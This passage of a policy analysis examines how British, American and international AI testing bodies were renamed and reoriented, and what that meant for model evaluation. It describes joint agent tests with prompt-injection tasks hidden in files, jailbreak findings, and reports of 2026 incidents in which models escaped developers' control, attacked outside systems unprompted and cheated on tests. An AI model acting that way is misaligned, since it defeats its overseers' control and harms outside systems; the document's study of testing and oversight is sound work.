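Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on the same day, told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as far as the law allows. CAISI therefore became CAISSI. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, but the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI (Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*), so the centre's subject did not change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks that Howard Lutnick set in June 2025, when the first renaming gave the centre a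 new remit.

Five days after the lunch, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, who as director of national intelligence oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The Associated Press's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and Wiles.

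The force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches among the force's subjects. Trump said he had formed the force after the accord, but he had not given it a role in enforcing the companies' promises, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes.

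Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", because being first would let the United States deal better with dangers from its adversaries (AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)). On this view, American leadership is itself a safety measure. That makes sense for dangers from a hostile state, but it does not help with a model that slips out of its American developer's control, as several had that summer.

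The last change was to the centre's reporting line. On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not name. The centre still formally belonged to NIST and the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement and spoke instead about the new force and continued American leadership.

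### Rank against openness

Some people think testing gained from these changes. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that a formal process, even a voluntary one with a secret benchmark, would be better than access on terms that officials set case by case. Bessent and Cairncross evidently believed security officials should have more say. The Associated Press also mentions unnamed people who argue that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

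Supporters of the move have a reasonable case that the government now treats testing as more urgent. In June 2025 Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A year later the president had signed an order on early access, and the head of the NSA had a personal part in it. The NSA also knows how real attackers work, which a small civilian office cannot easily learn.

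But security officials gained most of the new status, and CAISI gained little. The centre still received only $10 million a year from Congress, apart from a temporary loan, and had no permanent director. Its tests had little influence on the decisions about Mythos and GPT-5.6. Closeness to the White House may still bring the centre more money, but had not by November.

Others think testing lost more than it gained. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked what part government testing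 still plays if companies also set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators. Liu and the five senators also object to unchecked judgement and hidden rules.

The critics are clearly right about openness. The assessments of American models stopped, the framework stayed secret, and officials withheld documents even after an agreement in a lawsuit. Openness had partly recovered by early December, when NIST listed new guidance from the centre on responding to incidents during AI training and testing. NIST was also seeking comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the difference that AI makes to what people can do. Such guidance is useful to other testers, but the public cannot learn from it how any particular model performed.

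The evidence on independence is weaker. CAISI never had legal protection for its independence, and a commerce secretary could already tell it what to do. The report of an informal line to the White House depends on two anonymous sources, and nobody has produced a finding that officials altered. Still, publication had given the centre some protection by letting the public see awkward findings, such as those on DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost. The White House would not need to alter a finding it disliked if that finding stayed inside the government.

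The June order is only partly responsible for the subjects dropped from testing. Lutnick had already left bias and harm to users out of CAISI's remit in 2025, so Toh's complaint about consumers and civil rights applies at least as much to the first renaming as to the events of 2026. Under the June order, biological and chemical weapons remained in the centre's remit, but only hacking ability can now bring a model into the NSA-led process.

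## What happened to the international network and to evaluators in other countries?

The American and British pattern holds only partly in other countries. In December 2025 the international network of testing bodies dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done. But Canada, Japan and Singapore kept the word in their institutes' names, and Australia founded a safety institute just as its government gave up plans for mandatory rules. The European Union delayed much of its AI law for the sake of competitiveness but kept its legal power to test frontier models. By early December 2026 it had not publicly used that power.

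### A new name in San Diego

The Network's members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the NeurIPS conference, and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The ten members stayed the same, and Britain became coordinator. The United States had been the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

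The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the removal of "safety" from the Network's name to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". This explains very little, since rapid progress in AI is at least as good a reason to work on safety. The trade press noticed the change at once, and Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described it as part of a trend. The American and British members had already dropped the word from their own names, so the Network's old name no longer fitted two of its ten members. That may well be the real reason for the change, but no member has said so.

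The 2024 mission statement and the 2025 announcement differ most in the purpose they give for testing. In 2024 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The 2025 announcement uses "safety" only in the network's old name and mentions no risk or harm. It says that AI will bring innovations, jobs and business opportunities, and that public trust is vital to its adoption. It keeps shared science and common testing practice but omits one of the four original areas of work, the inclusion of countries with less capacity.

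Britain wrote the announcement, so the passage on jobs and adoption is better evidence of what British ministers wanted to emphasise than of what all ten members thought. NIST described the network differently in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), writing that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for American interests there. The other nine members are unlikely to give the same reason for belonging, but members can agree on a name about measurement while disagreeing about what the measurements are for.

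### The joint tests came first

The Network ran three joint tests before it changed its name and does not seem to have run a fourth. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) makes this order slightly unclear, because the web page was updated in June 2026 to credit the third test to the Network under its new name.

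The first test accompanied the launch in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and six other members joined them, according to the Australian department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States is not on that list or the list for the third test. The second test came out three weeks after Trump took office, so his administration may not be the reason the United States was absent.

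The third test, published in July 2025, was the largest. It concerned AI agents and had two parts. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe in detail. The testers started with 158 tasks in English, half on fraud and half on leaks. Members then translated them into eight other languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The tasks came in three kinds:

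- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent has to read contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails and it does not simply refuse the original task.
- The user's request is harmless but vague or risky. For example, the user may want the agent to post several messages, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks what to do.

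The agents worked with simulated tools, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. Two other models judged each agent's whole record, including its reasoning, and human speakers of each language checked the results.

The agents did badly. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a pass rate of about 40% in English, slightly above the rate for the other languages overall. The better agent reached about 57% in its best language and the weaker one about 35%. In an earlier joint test of ordinary conversation, the best results were around 99%, though with different models and topics.

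An agent could fail by doing something dangerous, but also by refusing a harmless request or, in the third kind of task, by being unable to work the tools. Some failures therefore showed a lack of skill, and the figures don't mean that the agents did something dangerous in more than half of the tasks. UK AISI's account recommends that human graders record more than a pass or a fail, to separate a lack of skill from a lack of safety.

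The results for the judge models are probably more useful to other testers. One model disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, and in most languages the models were more lenient than the humans. Testing bodies rely on automatic grading because people cannot read thousands of agent records. An error rate that high, mostly on the lenient side, would make unsafe agents look safer than they are.

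Britain led the second part, on cyber attacks. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models the same hacking challenges and varied the settings, such as the number of attempts and the amount of text allowed per attempt. Doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) added almost no successes. Faults in the virtual computers used for the tests mattered more. The models ran into them in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate the models' abilities.

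The members anonymised all the models and said they were mainly interested in the methods. Unlike the 2024 test of Claude, the joint tests therefore gave the public no information about a particular product. The tests did let smaller countries contribute. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and France supplied tasks from an existing benchmark.

### Guidance under the new name

Since the renaming, the Network has mainly published advice. In February 2026 it released eight points on which its members agreed, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most of them are uncontroversial. Testers should know why they are running a test, check its quality, describe each test separately, state how uncertain the results are, and explain the main findings in words policymakers can follow. They should also consider different languages and cultures, which the joint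 tests had shown to matter.

The members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable by others. But four months later, American officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

One of the five open questions is whether testers should use a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real-world harm. Risk assessment was one of the Network's three priorities in 2024, according to ANSI. By 2026 the members were still discussing whether a test needs to be about risk at all, since some tests only measure how well a model performs.

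The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who are independent of the developer, and takes them through a test in order:

1. Decide what the test is for and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Survey existing benchmarks. Avoid those on which the best models already score so high that nobody can tell them apart, and those whose questions a model may have seen in training.
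3. Choose the prompts, settings and scoring rules, and grade every model's answers in the same way.
4. Try to get the model's best performance.
5. Run the test, keep records and look for faults. Check automatic grades against human ones on a sample.

This is sound advice, but the guide mostly covers tests of ability in which a computer grades the answers. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The excluded tests bear most directly on the incidents of 2026. The members announced the guide in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents did something nobody had asked them to do.

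But the guide's narrow scope is weak evidence that the new name changed the Network's priorities. New testers usually start with automated tests, and the guide refers readers to existing advice on agents by NIST and METR. The members also plan to address agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide's stated purpose did change. It presents independent testing as a way to build trust and support "confident adoption", and one of its examples is a company that wants to screen job applicants.

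### Europe's legal power to test

The EU AI Office seems to be the only member of the Network that can evaluate a frontier model against its developer's wishes. Its power comes from the AI Act, which sets out a series of steps:

- **Ask.** Under Article 91, the Office can require a developer to hand over documents and other information.
- **Evaluate.** Under Article 92, it can test the model if that information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a risk on a European scale. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts.
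- **Correct.** Under Article 93, it can request changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model or take it off the European market.
- **Fine.** Under Article 101, a developer that ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The EU kept to that date while loosening other parts of the law. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In February 2025 the Commission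 had also announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

The EU's turn towards competitiveness helped businesses that build AI into products or use it for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, much more than it helped developers of frontier models. The Omnibus also prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

### Has the EU tested anything?

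The Office has started on the first step. On 29 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, outside testing and how companies monitor models already on the market (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In the autumn it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

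On 4 December the Commission still said it was only requesting information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Nobody has reported an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission has had this power for only four months, and the law calls for questions before tests, but campaigners are impatient. An open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* asks EU leaders to move from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims itself, because the strictest duties depend largely on what the companies declare.

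The Office may have too few people for that. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff. The Office can also call on a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a panel of 60 independent experts (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has criticized the idea of a race to superintelligence, chairs the panel.

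The Act also may not cover most of the 2026 incidents, because they happened during testing and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the courts accept that reading, the Office could act after an escape but would have little power to inspect the tests that might prevent one.

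Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone would not be enough, because developers still decide much of what counts as "safe", which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and the law does not require them to disclose these as choices they made. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would let the EU AI Office compare companies without telling them how to choose.

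### Law in Brussels, access in London

By the autumn of 2026 the law had done little to help European testers, as the case of Anthropic's Mythos model shows. By April, British testers had examined Mythos Preview and published their findings, while European authorities had seen almost nothing of it (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*). By May, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access, whereas OpenAI offered its own cyber model unprompted (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*).

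In September, Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA was the tester rather than the AI Office. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which had first proposed access in late May (Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)).

In this case, a voluntary relationship with experienced testers got one model examined about five months sooner than the EU managed. That doesn't mean statutory powers don't work, because the Commission could not enforce anything until August, and the White House's limits on foreign access also delayed the talks. The new powers may even have helped to settle the talks, though nobody involved has said so. A developer's refusal would be a harder test of the voluntary approach, because UK AISI could only ask again, whereas the AI Office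 could impose a fine.

The AI Office had also done some hands-on testing before it had any enforcement powers. It was one of the three members that ran the cyber tests in the Network's third exercise (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)). The models tested were open, so the Office didn't need permission to test them.

### Institutes that kept the word "safety"

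**Singapore** designated an existing university research centre as its AI Safety Institute in May 2024. It has paid particular attention to how businesses use AI. Its paper for the Seoul meeting covers testing whole AI systems, such as a company's chatbot with its data and tools, instead of the model alone. The Network's guide also refers readers to a Singaporean government kit for testing such applications. Singapore's approach therefore included opportunity from the start, without a change to the institute's name.

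**Japan** founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. That September, the institute published guides to evaluating AI and to attacking it to find weaknesses. The institute still has "Safety" in its name, although Japan has since adopted an AI law that favours innovation.

**Canada** launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Seven months later the country's new AI minister promised fewer warnings and less regulation, but the institute was still called the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute in July 2026. That month it published an argument for "maximum transparency" by evaluators, except about details that would help people misuse models or let developers train on the test questions.

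**Australia** is the clearest exception to the pattern. Researchers from its national science agency took part in the joint tests before the country had an institute. In November 2025 the government announced one, with A$29.9 million in funding, and about a week later it shelved the mandatory guardrails. It seems to have treated testing partly as a substitute for regulation. British ministers, by contrast, kept an existing institute and changed its name.

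**France** created the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) at the end of January 2025, days before the Paris summit, under the office that coordinates national defence and security. Its name never included the English word "safety" and already contained "evaluation" and "security", the words that the Network and Britain would choose later that year. INESIA brings together existing public bodies and has no legal personality. In 2026 it published advice that testers short of money and time should first ask what decision a test could change.

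South Korea has gone furthest towards putting an institute into law. It opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a public electronics research institute. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows but does not require the science minister to operate a safety institute. The British and American bodies have no such provision.

| Body | Name change | Remit change | Work published | Legal basis |
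|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | "Safety" dropped, December 2025 | From cooperation on safety to the science of measurement | Joint tests before the change, guidance after it | Non-binding statement |
| Britain | "Safety" to "Security", February 2025 | Bias and free speech out, crime in | Cyber reports on named models, research on alignment and monitoring | No statute |
| United States | "Safety" dropped, June 2025; renamed again in autumn 2026 | Demonstrable security risks, foreign AI | Reports on Chinese models, testing guidance | No statute |
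| EU AI Office | None | Enforcement powers added, August 2026 | Joint cyber tests; no known Article 92 evaluation | AI Act |
| Singapore | None | No clear change | Joint tests, paper on testing AI systems | Government designation |
| Japan | None | No clear change | Testing guides, joint tests | Government decision |
| Canada | None | No clear change | Joint tests, paper on transparency | Government decision |
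| Australia | None; announced in November 2025 | New body | Joint tests, before the institute existed | Government decision |
| France | None | No clear change | Joint tests, paper on priorities | Government decision |
| South Korea | None known | No clear change | Joint tests | Named in the AI Basic Act |

The renaming was thus mostly British and American, though it spread to the international network the two countries shared with others. Part of the reason is probably that the word "safety" had become partisan in Washington but not in Tokyo or Ottawa. Politicians also had less to fight over at the smaller institutes, which mostly study methods, languages and business applications. These institutes rarely get access to unreleased American models, so their findings seldom embarrass a large developer or delay a product.

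That also limits what we can conclude from their stability. A government gives up little by keeping a safety institute that costs a few million dollars a year and cannot hold up a release. The EU is a harder test because its Office can impose costs on the largest American companies, and Trump has already attacked the EU for fining Google under a different law. If the Commission opens its proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will face the same pressure when deciding whether to run its first compulsory evaluation.

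## Does presenting testing as security or measurement protect it?

Presenting AI testing as security or measurement probably helps the testing survive under an unsympathetic government, but it protects the body that does the testing less reliably. The British institute did well under its new name. The American centre also kept testing, until cyber attacks became urgent enough for stronger agencies to take the lead. A security label also tends to push out tests for harms that involve no attacker, such as discrimination.

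### The argument for a new label

Several people who want governments to keep testing AI have accepted new labels for it or recommended them. Put together, their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A government keeps a programme if the programme serves something the government already wants.
2. Most governments want national security, reliable measurement and products that customers trust.
3. The most important tests are much the same whatever a government calls them.
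4. A new label therefore keeps the important work alive.

Whittlestone comes closest to making the whole case, suggesting that AISI's monitoring can help one ministry spot useful technology and another understand threats from abroad. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, defended the work after both institutes were renamed. He said of the British change, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). Four months later he described the American change as the same core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) urged the Trump administration to keep the American institute and argued that government testing was urgently needed "under whatever name".

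These were early reactions, and Carson's group had a reason to make the new name sound harmless because it wanted Congress to give the American centre more resources and authority. Enough has happened since then to check the argument's assumptions.

### Does a good fit protect the testers?

American model testing suited two very different administrations. In November 2024, while it still had "Safety" in its name, the American institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce with specialists from the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* gives the taskforce's purpose as addressing national security concerns and strengthening American leadership in AI innovation. Biden's testers were thus already using the language Howard Lutnick used seven months later. The taskforce continued after the institute was renamed and had members from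 more than 10 agencies by May 2026. The work seems to have mattered more than the label, since the taskforce had its security purpose before the renaming.

Testing's good fit with that purpose protected the testing better than it protected CAISI, whose trouble started when the purpose became more important. A small office can work undisturbed on a subject that few powerful people care about, but others want to run the work once the subject becomes a top priority. After Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the White House, the June 2026 order gave the NSA the central role in cyber testing and did not mention CAISI. The *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times reported that the halt to CAISI's public work had put the office's future in jeopardy. Analysts told the newspaper that security agencies were unlikely to share findings the way a civilian office had.

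A security purpose does not reliably protect security agencies either, even when their work serves the government's priorities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is one of the three bodies that the June order put in charge of building the classified tests. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed taking another $700 million from its budget.

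CAISI gained some defenders by being useful to industry. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing as much as possible. His letter praised the NSA's expertise and proposed that it work with CAISI. It also argued that openness helps the United States compete, because published findings help American researchers and companies build better models and tests. CAISI published its assessment of a Chinese model three weeks later, but there is no evidence that the letter was the reason.

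### Which tests need an attacker?

Whether the important tests continue when testing is presented as security depends on how safety differs from security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car that drives well but is easy to hack is safe but not secure. A medical system can protect its data perfectly and still be unsafe because of built-in bias.

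Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the numbers differ, noise has changed the message. A checksum can't reliably detect deliberate changes, because whoever alters the message can calculate a new checksum to match. Detecting those changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

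In that example, the security tool also catches accidents, because the code stops matching whether noise or a forger changed the message. Security tests of AI models are less suited to catching accidents, so presenting testing as security can leave accidents less well covered. An exercise in which experts attack a model mainly shows what a determined person can make it do. It reveals much less about how often the model goes wrong for an ordinary user who isn't under attack.

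British ministers also use "security" more broadly than Lin and colleagues do, to include protection against people who use AI to attack others. The table compares what happened to each kind of test under the new labels.

| Subject of the test | Attacker needed? | Britain since February 2025 | United States since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyber attacks and weapons | Yes | Continues | Continues, but little published on American models |
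| Jailbreaks and hijacking | Yes | Continues | Continues |
| Models that deceive people or escape control | No | Research has grown | In the AI Action Plan, but not on Lutnick's list |
| Effects on users | No | Research continues | Not named in the remit |
| Discrimination | No | Taken out of the remit | Not named in the remit |

The clearest loss is attention to discrimination. Rishi Sunak said in 2023 that Britain's AISI would explore every risk, from social harms such as bias to the most extreme dangers (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society, told the newspaper it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan to deal with such harms. AISI had hardly worked on bias, so little testing stopped when it dropped the subject, but the decision also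 ended the prospect that a public body with access to unreleased models would look for bias.

Research on **effects on users** continued in Britain, though it has no obvious place under AISI's new name. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint research with AISI on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft's parallel agreement with CAISI does not include such research, though it covers unexpected behaviour and failures as well as misuse.

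**Ordinary accidents** are different because there was little established testing to lose. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, says in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that there is no standard process for testing how safely an agent acts, even when it books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is right, Kapoor explains, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. Presenting testing as security didn't cause this gap, but it gives a government little reason to fill it.

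Critics of the British renaming most feared that work on **loss of control** would be dropped. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) compares concentrating on misuse to worrying only about the pilot and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. That was a fair objection to the government's announcement, but ten days later Kyle (2025) told MPs that risks might also come from the models themselves, and AISI's research on those risks grew. In the United States, work on loss of control continues mainly as research. NIST features a post by staff at its AI centre on models that cheat in tests of AI agents, but under the June order only a model's hacking ability can qualify it as a covered frontier model.

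Loss of control may fit a security label better than discrimination does because testers can treat the model itself as the attacker. Checking whether an AI system can get past its monitors is much like checking whether a dishonest employee could. A test for unfair treatment of patients is harder to frame as a security exercise.

The claim that the important tests survive also depends on which tests are considered important. Brookings and the Center for AI Policy both accepted a new label but would have kept different tests. Brookings named biological weapons, disinformation and cyber attacks as the real dangers, called existential risk speculative and distracting, and approved of the new British name partly because it moved attention away from that risk. The Center for AI Policy thought arguing over names was a waste of time, but only if testers kept looking for faults in the models as well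 as misuse. The incidents of 2026, in which models attacked outside systems without a hostile user, support the Center for AI Policy's view.

### Measurement without a verdict

Measurement sounds more neutral than security, and it suits NIST because it is the agency's main business. According to NIST, Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, described the work as "measurement science" when announcing the May 2026 agreements with developers. That July, NIST presented the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

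In Britain and the United States there was hardly any duty to act on test results, which weakens the worry that measurement keeps the tests but removes that duty. Rost rates AISI as "failing" on whether outsiders have the authority to correct or stop an AI system, because it cannot make a developer disclose information, change a model or delay a release. Nobody has to tell Parliament if a company refuses access. All of this was also true when the institute was called the AI Safety Institute.

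The label may still change what people expect from a test. Calling it a safety test raises the question of how much danger is too much, whereas a measurement can end with a score. The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 planned to agree on thresholds for severe risk, while the international network's 2026 guide mostly explains how to get a reliable score.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that thresholds are essential because they express how much risk a society will accept. They use the term "safety revisionism" for the way AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over that decision and replaced established safety methods with vague alternatives, which make it easier to adopt AI for military use. On their account, safety methods began to weaken while the work was still called "safety", so bringing back the old names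 would not reverse the decline.

Measurements can lead to action without a new law. Tom's Hardware reports that the AI Action Plan directed American regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing laws to AI. Developers also act on some findings voluntarily. Computer Weekly reports that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which defeats all of a model's safety rules, but needed several hours on later models. AISI's advice may have contributed to that improvement, though companies had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

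Presenting testing as measurement can also make government testers easier to replace, because a company that only needs a credible score can get one elsewhere. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Anthropic then helped the consulting firm Accenture set up an evaluation practice. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes these arrangements and warns that such evaluation depends on the developers' goodwill; disputes over publishing findings had already begun.

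A government has more to offer when testing focuses on security. Microsoft says that only bodies such as CAISI and AISI, and the agencies they work with, have the expertise to test for national security risks. Microsoft was announcing a partnership with CAISI and AISI, so some flattery is likely, but a consulting firm would certainly struggle to get the same classified knowledge of weapons and hostile states.

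### The "verification retreat"

Seth and Sankarapu describe a "verification retreat" that includes the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes, the changing summit names and Google DeepMind's move away from ambitious attempts to work out what happens inside a model. They are most concerned with claims that something is absent, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, but they cannot rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test produces the same record as a model that has none.

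They caution that each of these institutional changes had its own cause. They see a common move away from treating checks for catastrophic risk before release as the main public aim, but they present this as a qualitative judgement and do not claim to have proved it. They also find that outside testing of models' behaviour grew over the same period, at AISI and at private groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

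So they describe a retreat in the depth of checking and in public emphasis, even though the amount of testing went up. They explain it by three separate pressures, the rush to release models, national competition and convenience, which all favour simpler tests. Lutnick's preference for "demonstrable" risks fits this explanation. But testers might not have looked deeper under the old names. The AI Action Plan, published after both renamings, proposed a research programme on how models work internally, with CAISI as a partner.

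### Does testing make people use AI?

Another way to defend testing to a government that wants growth is to argue that people will use AI more if they trust it. Kyle told Parliament that AI's benefits depended on dealing with its risks. Fuelle and Lang go further and call testing, evaluation and governance the methods for achieving adoption. For this to work, testers have to find something useful, buyers have to learn about it and trust AI more as a result, and that trust has to lead them to use it.

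There is little evidence that government testing of frontier models has had this effect. Fuelle and Lang offer no data. Brookings argues that companies will scare customers away if they rush untested models to market, and cites NIST's facial recognition testing as a precedent. Since 2017, NIST has tested software that developers submit voluntarily and ranked it by how accurately it identifies people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers can use the results to compare products, which makes this the best example anyone has offered. But Brookings gives no figures on whether the tests increased sales or only moved customers from worse products to better ones. Facial recognition is also easier to grade than a general-purpose model, since a match is either right or wrong, and no single score can cover everything such a model might do.

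Surveys show that people want assurance, but a change in their behavior would be stronger evidence. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's statement that the public does not want AI adopted without assurance of safety. Yet people and businesses took up AI quickly while governments kept most of their test results private, which means many customers cannot have made government testing a condition of using it. Testing may matter more to cautious buyers such as hospitals and public agencies. CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's buying agency, could eventually provide some evidence, because researchers could compare what agencies bought before and after the tests.

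The trust argument also conflicts with the security argument, because security agencies prefer to keep test results secret, and a buyer cannot trust a model more because of a secret result. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) contrasts the NSA's classified tests with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the public can see at least some of the criteria or records. Hickok predicts that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI for their use, and that foreign companies will avoid depending on models that Washington can switch off overnight.

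The two arguments also support testing for different things. Birtwistle warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. If trust is the goal, a government should want to test for discrimination, but the British government dropped that subject when it chose the security label.

Honest testing will sometimes reduce AI adoption, and it should. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek gave businesses reasons to avoid its models, and Brookings praised an earlier private report on DeepSeek's weaknesses as a public service. A government that judges its testers by how much AI people use gives them a reason to play down such findings. A better goal, though harder to promise in a growth plan, is for people to rely on AI where it works and avoid it where it does not.

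### Can a promoter be a fair judge?

The same problem affects a testing body that must also promote an industry. Lutnick said in the Commerce Department's statement that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, and he told it to resist foreign regulation of American technology. Britain had separated testing from promotion in 2023, when it left the search for uses of AI to other officials. That separation is incomplete, since most of AISI's later funding came through a growth programme.

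The published findings do not suggest that CAISI's staff distorted their results, and some, such as those on DeepSeek's low cost, were awkward for Lutnick. The bias is easier to see in CAISI's concentration on Chinese models, which can make American models look safer even if no tester alters a result.

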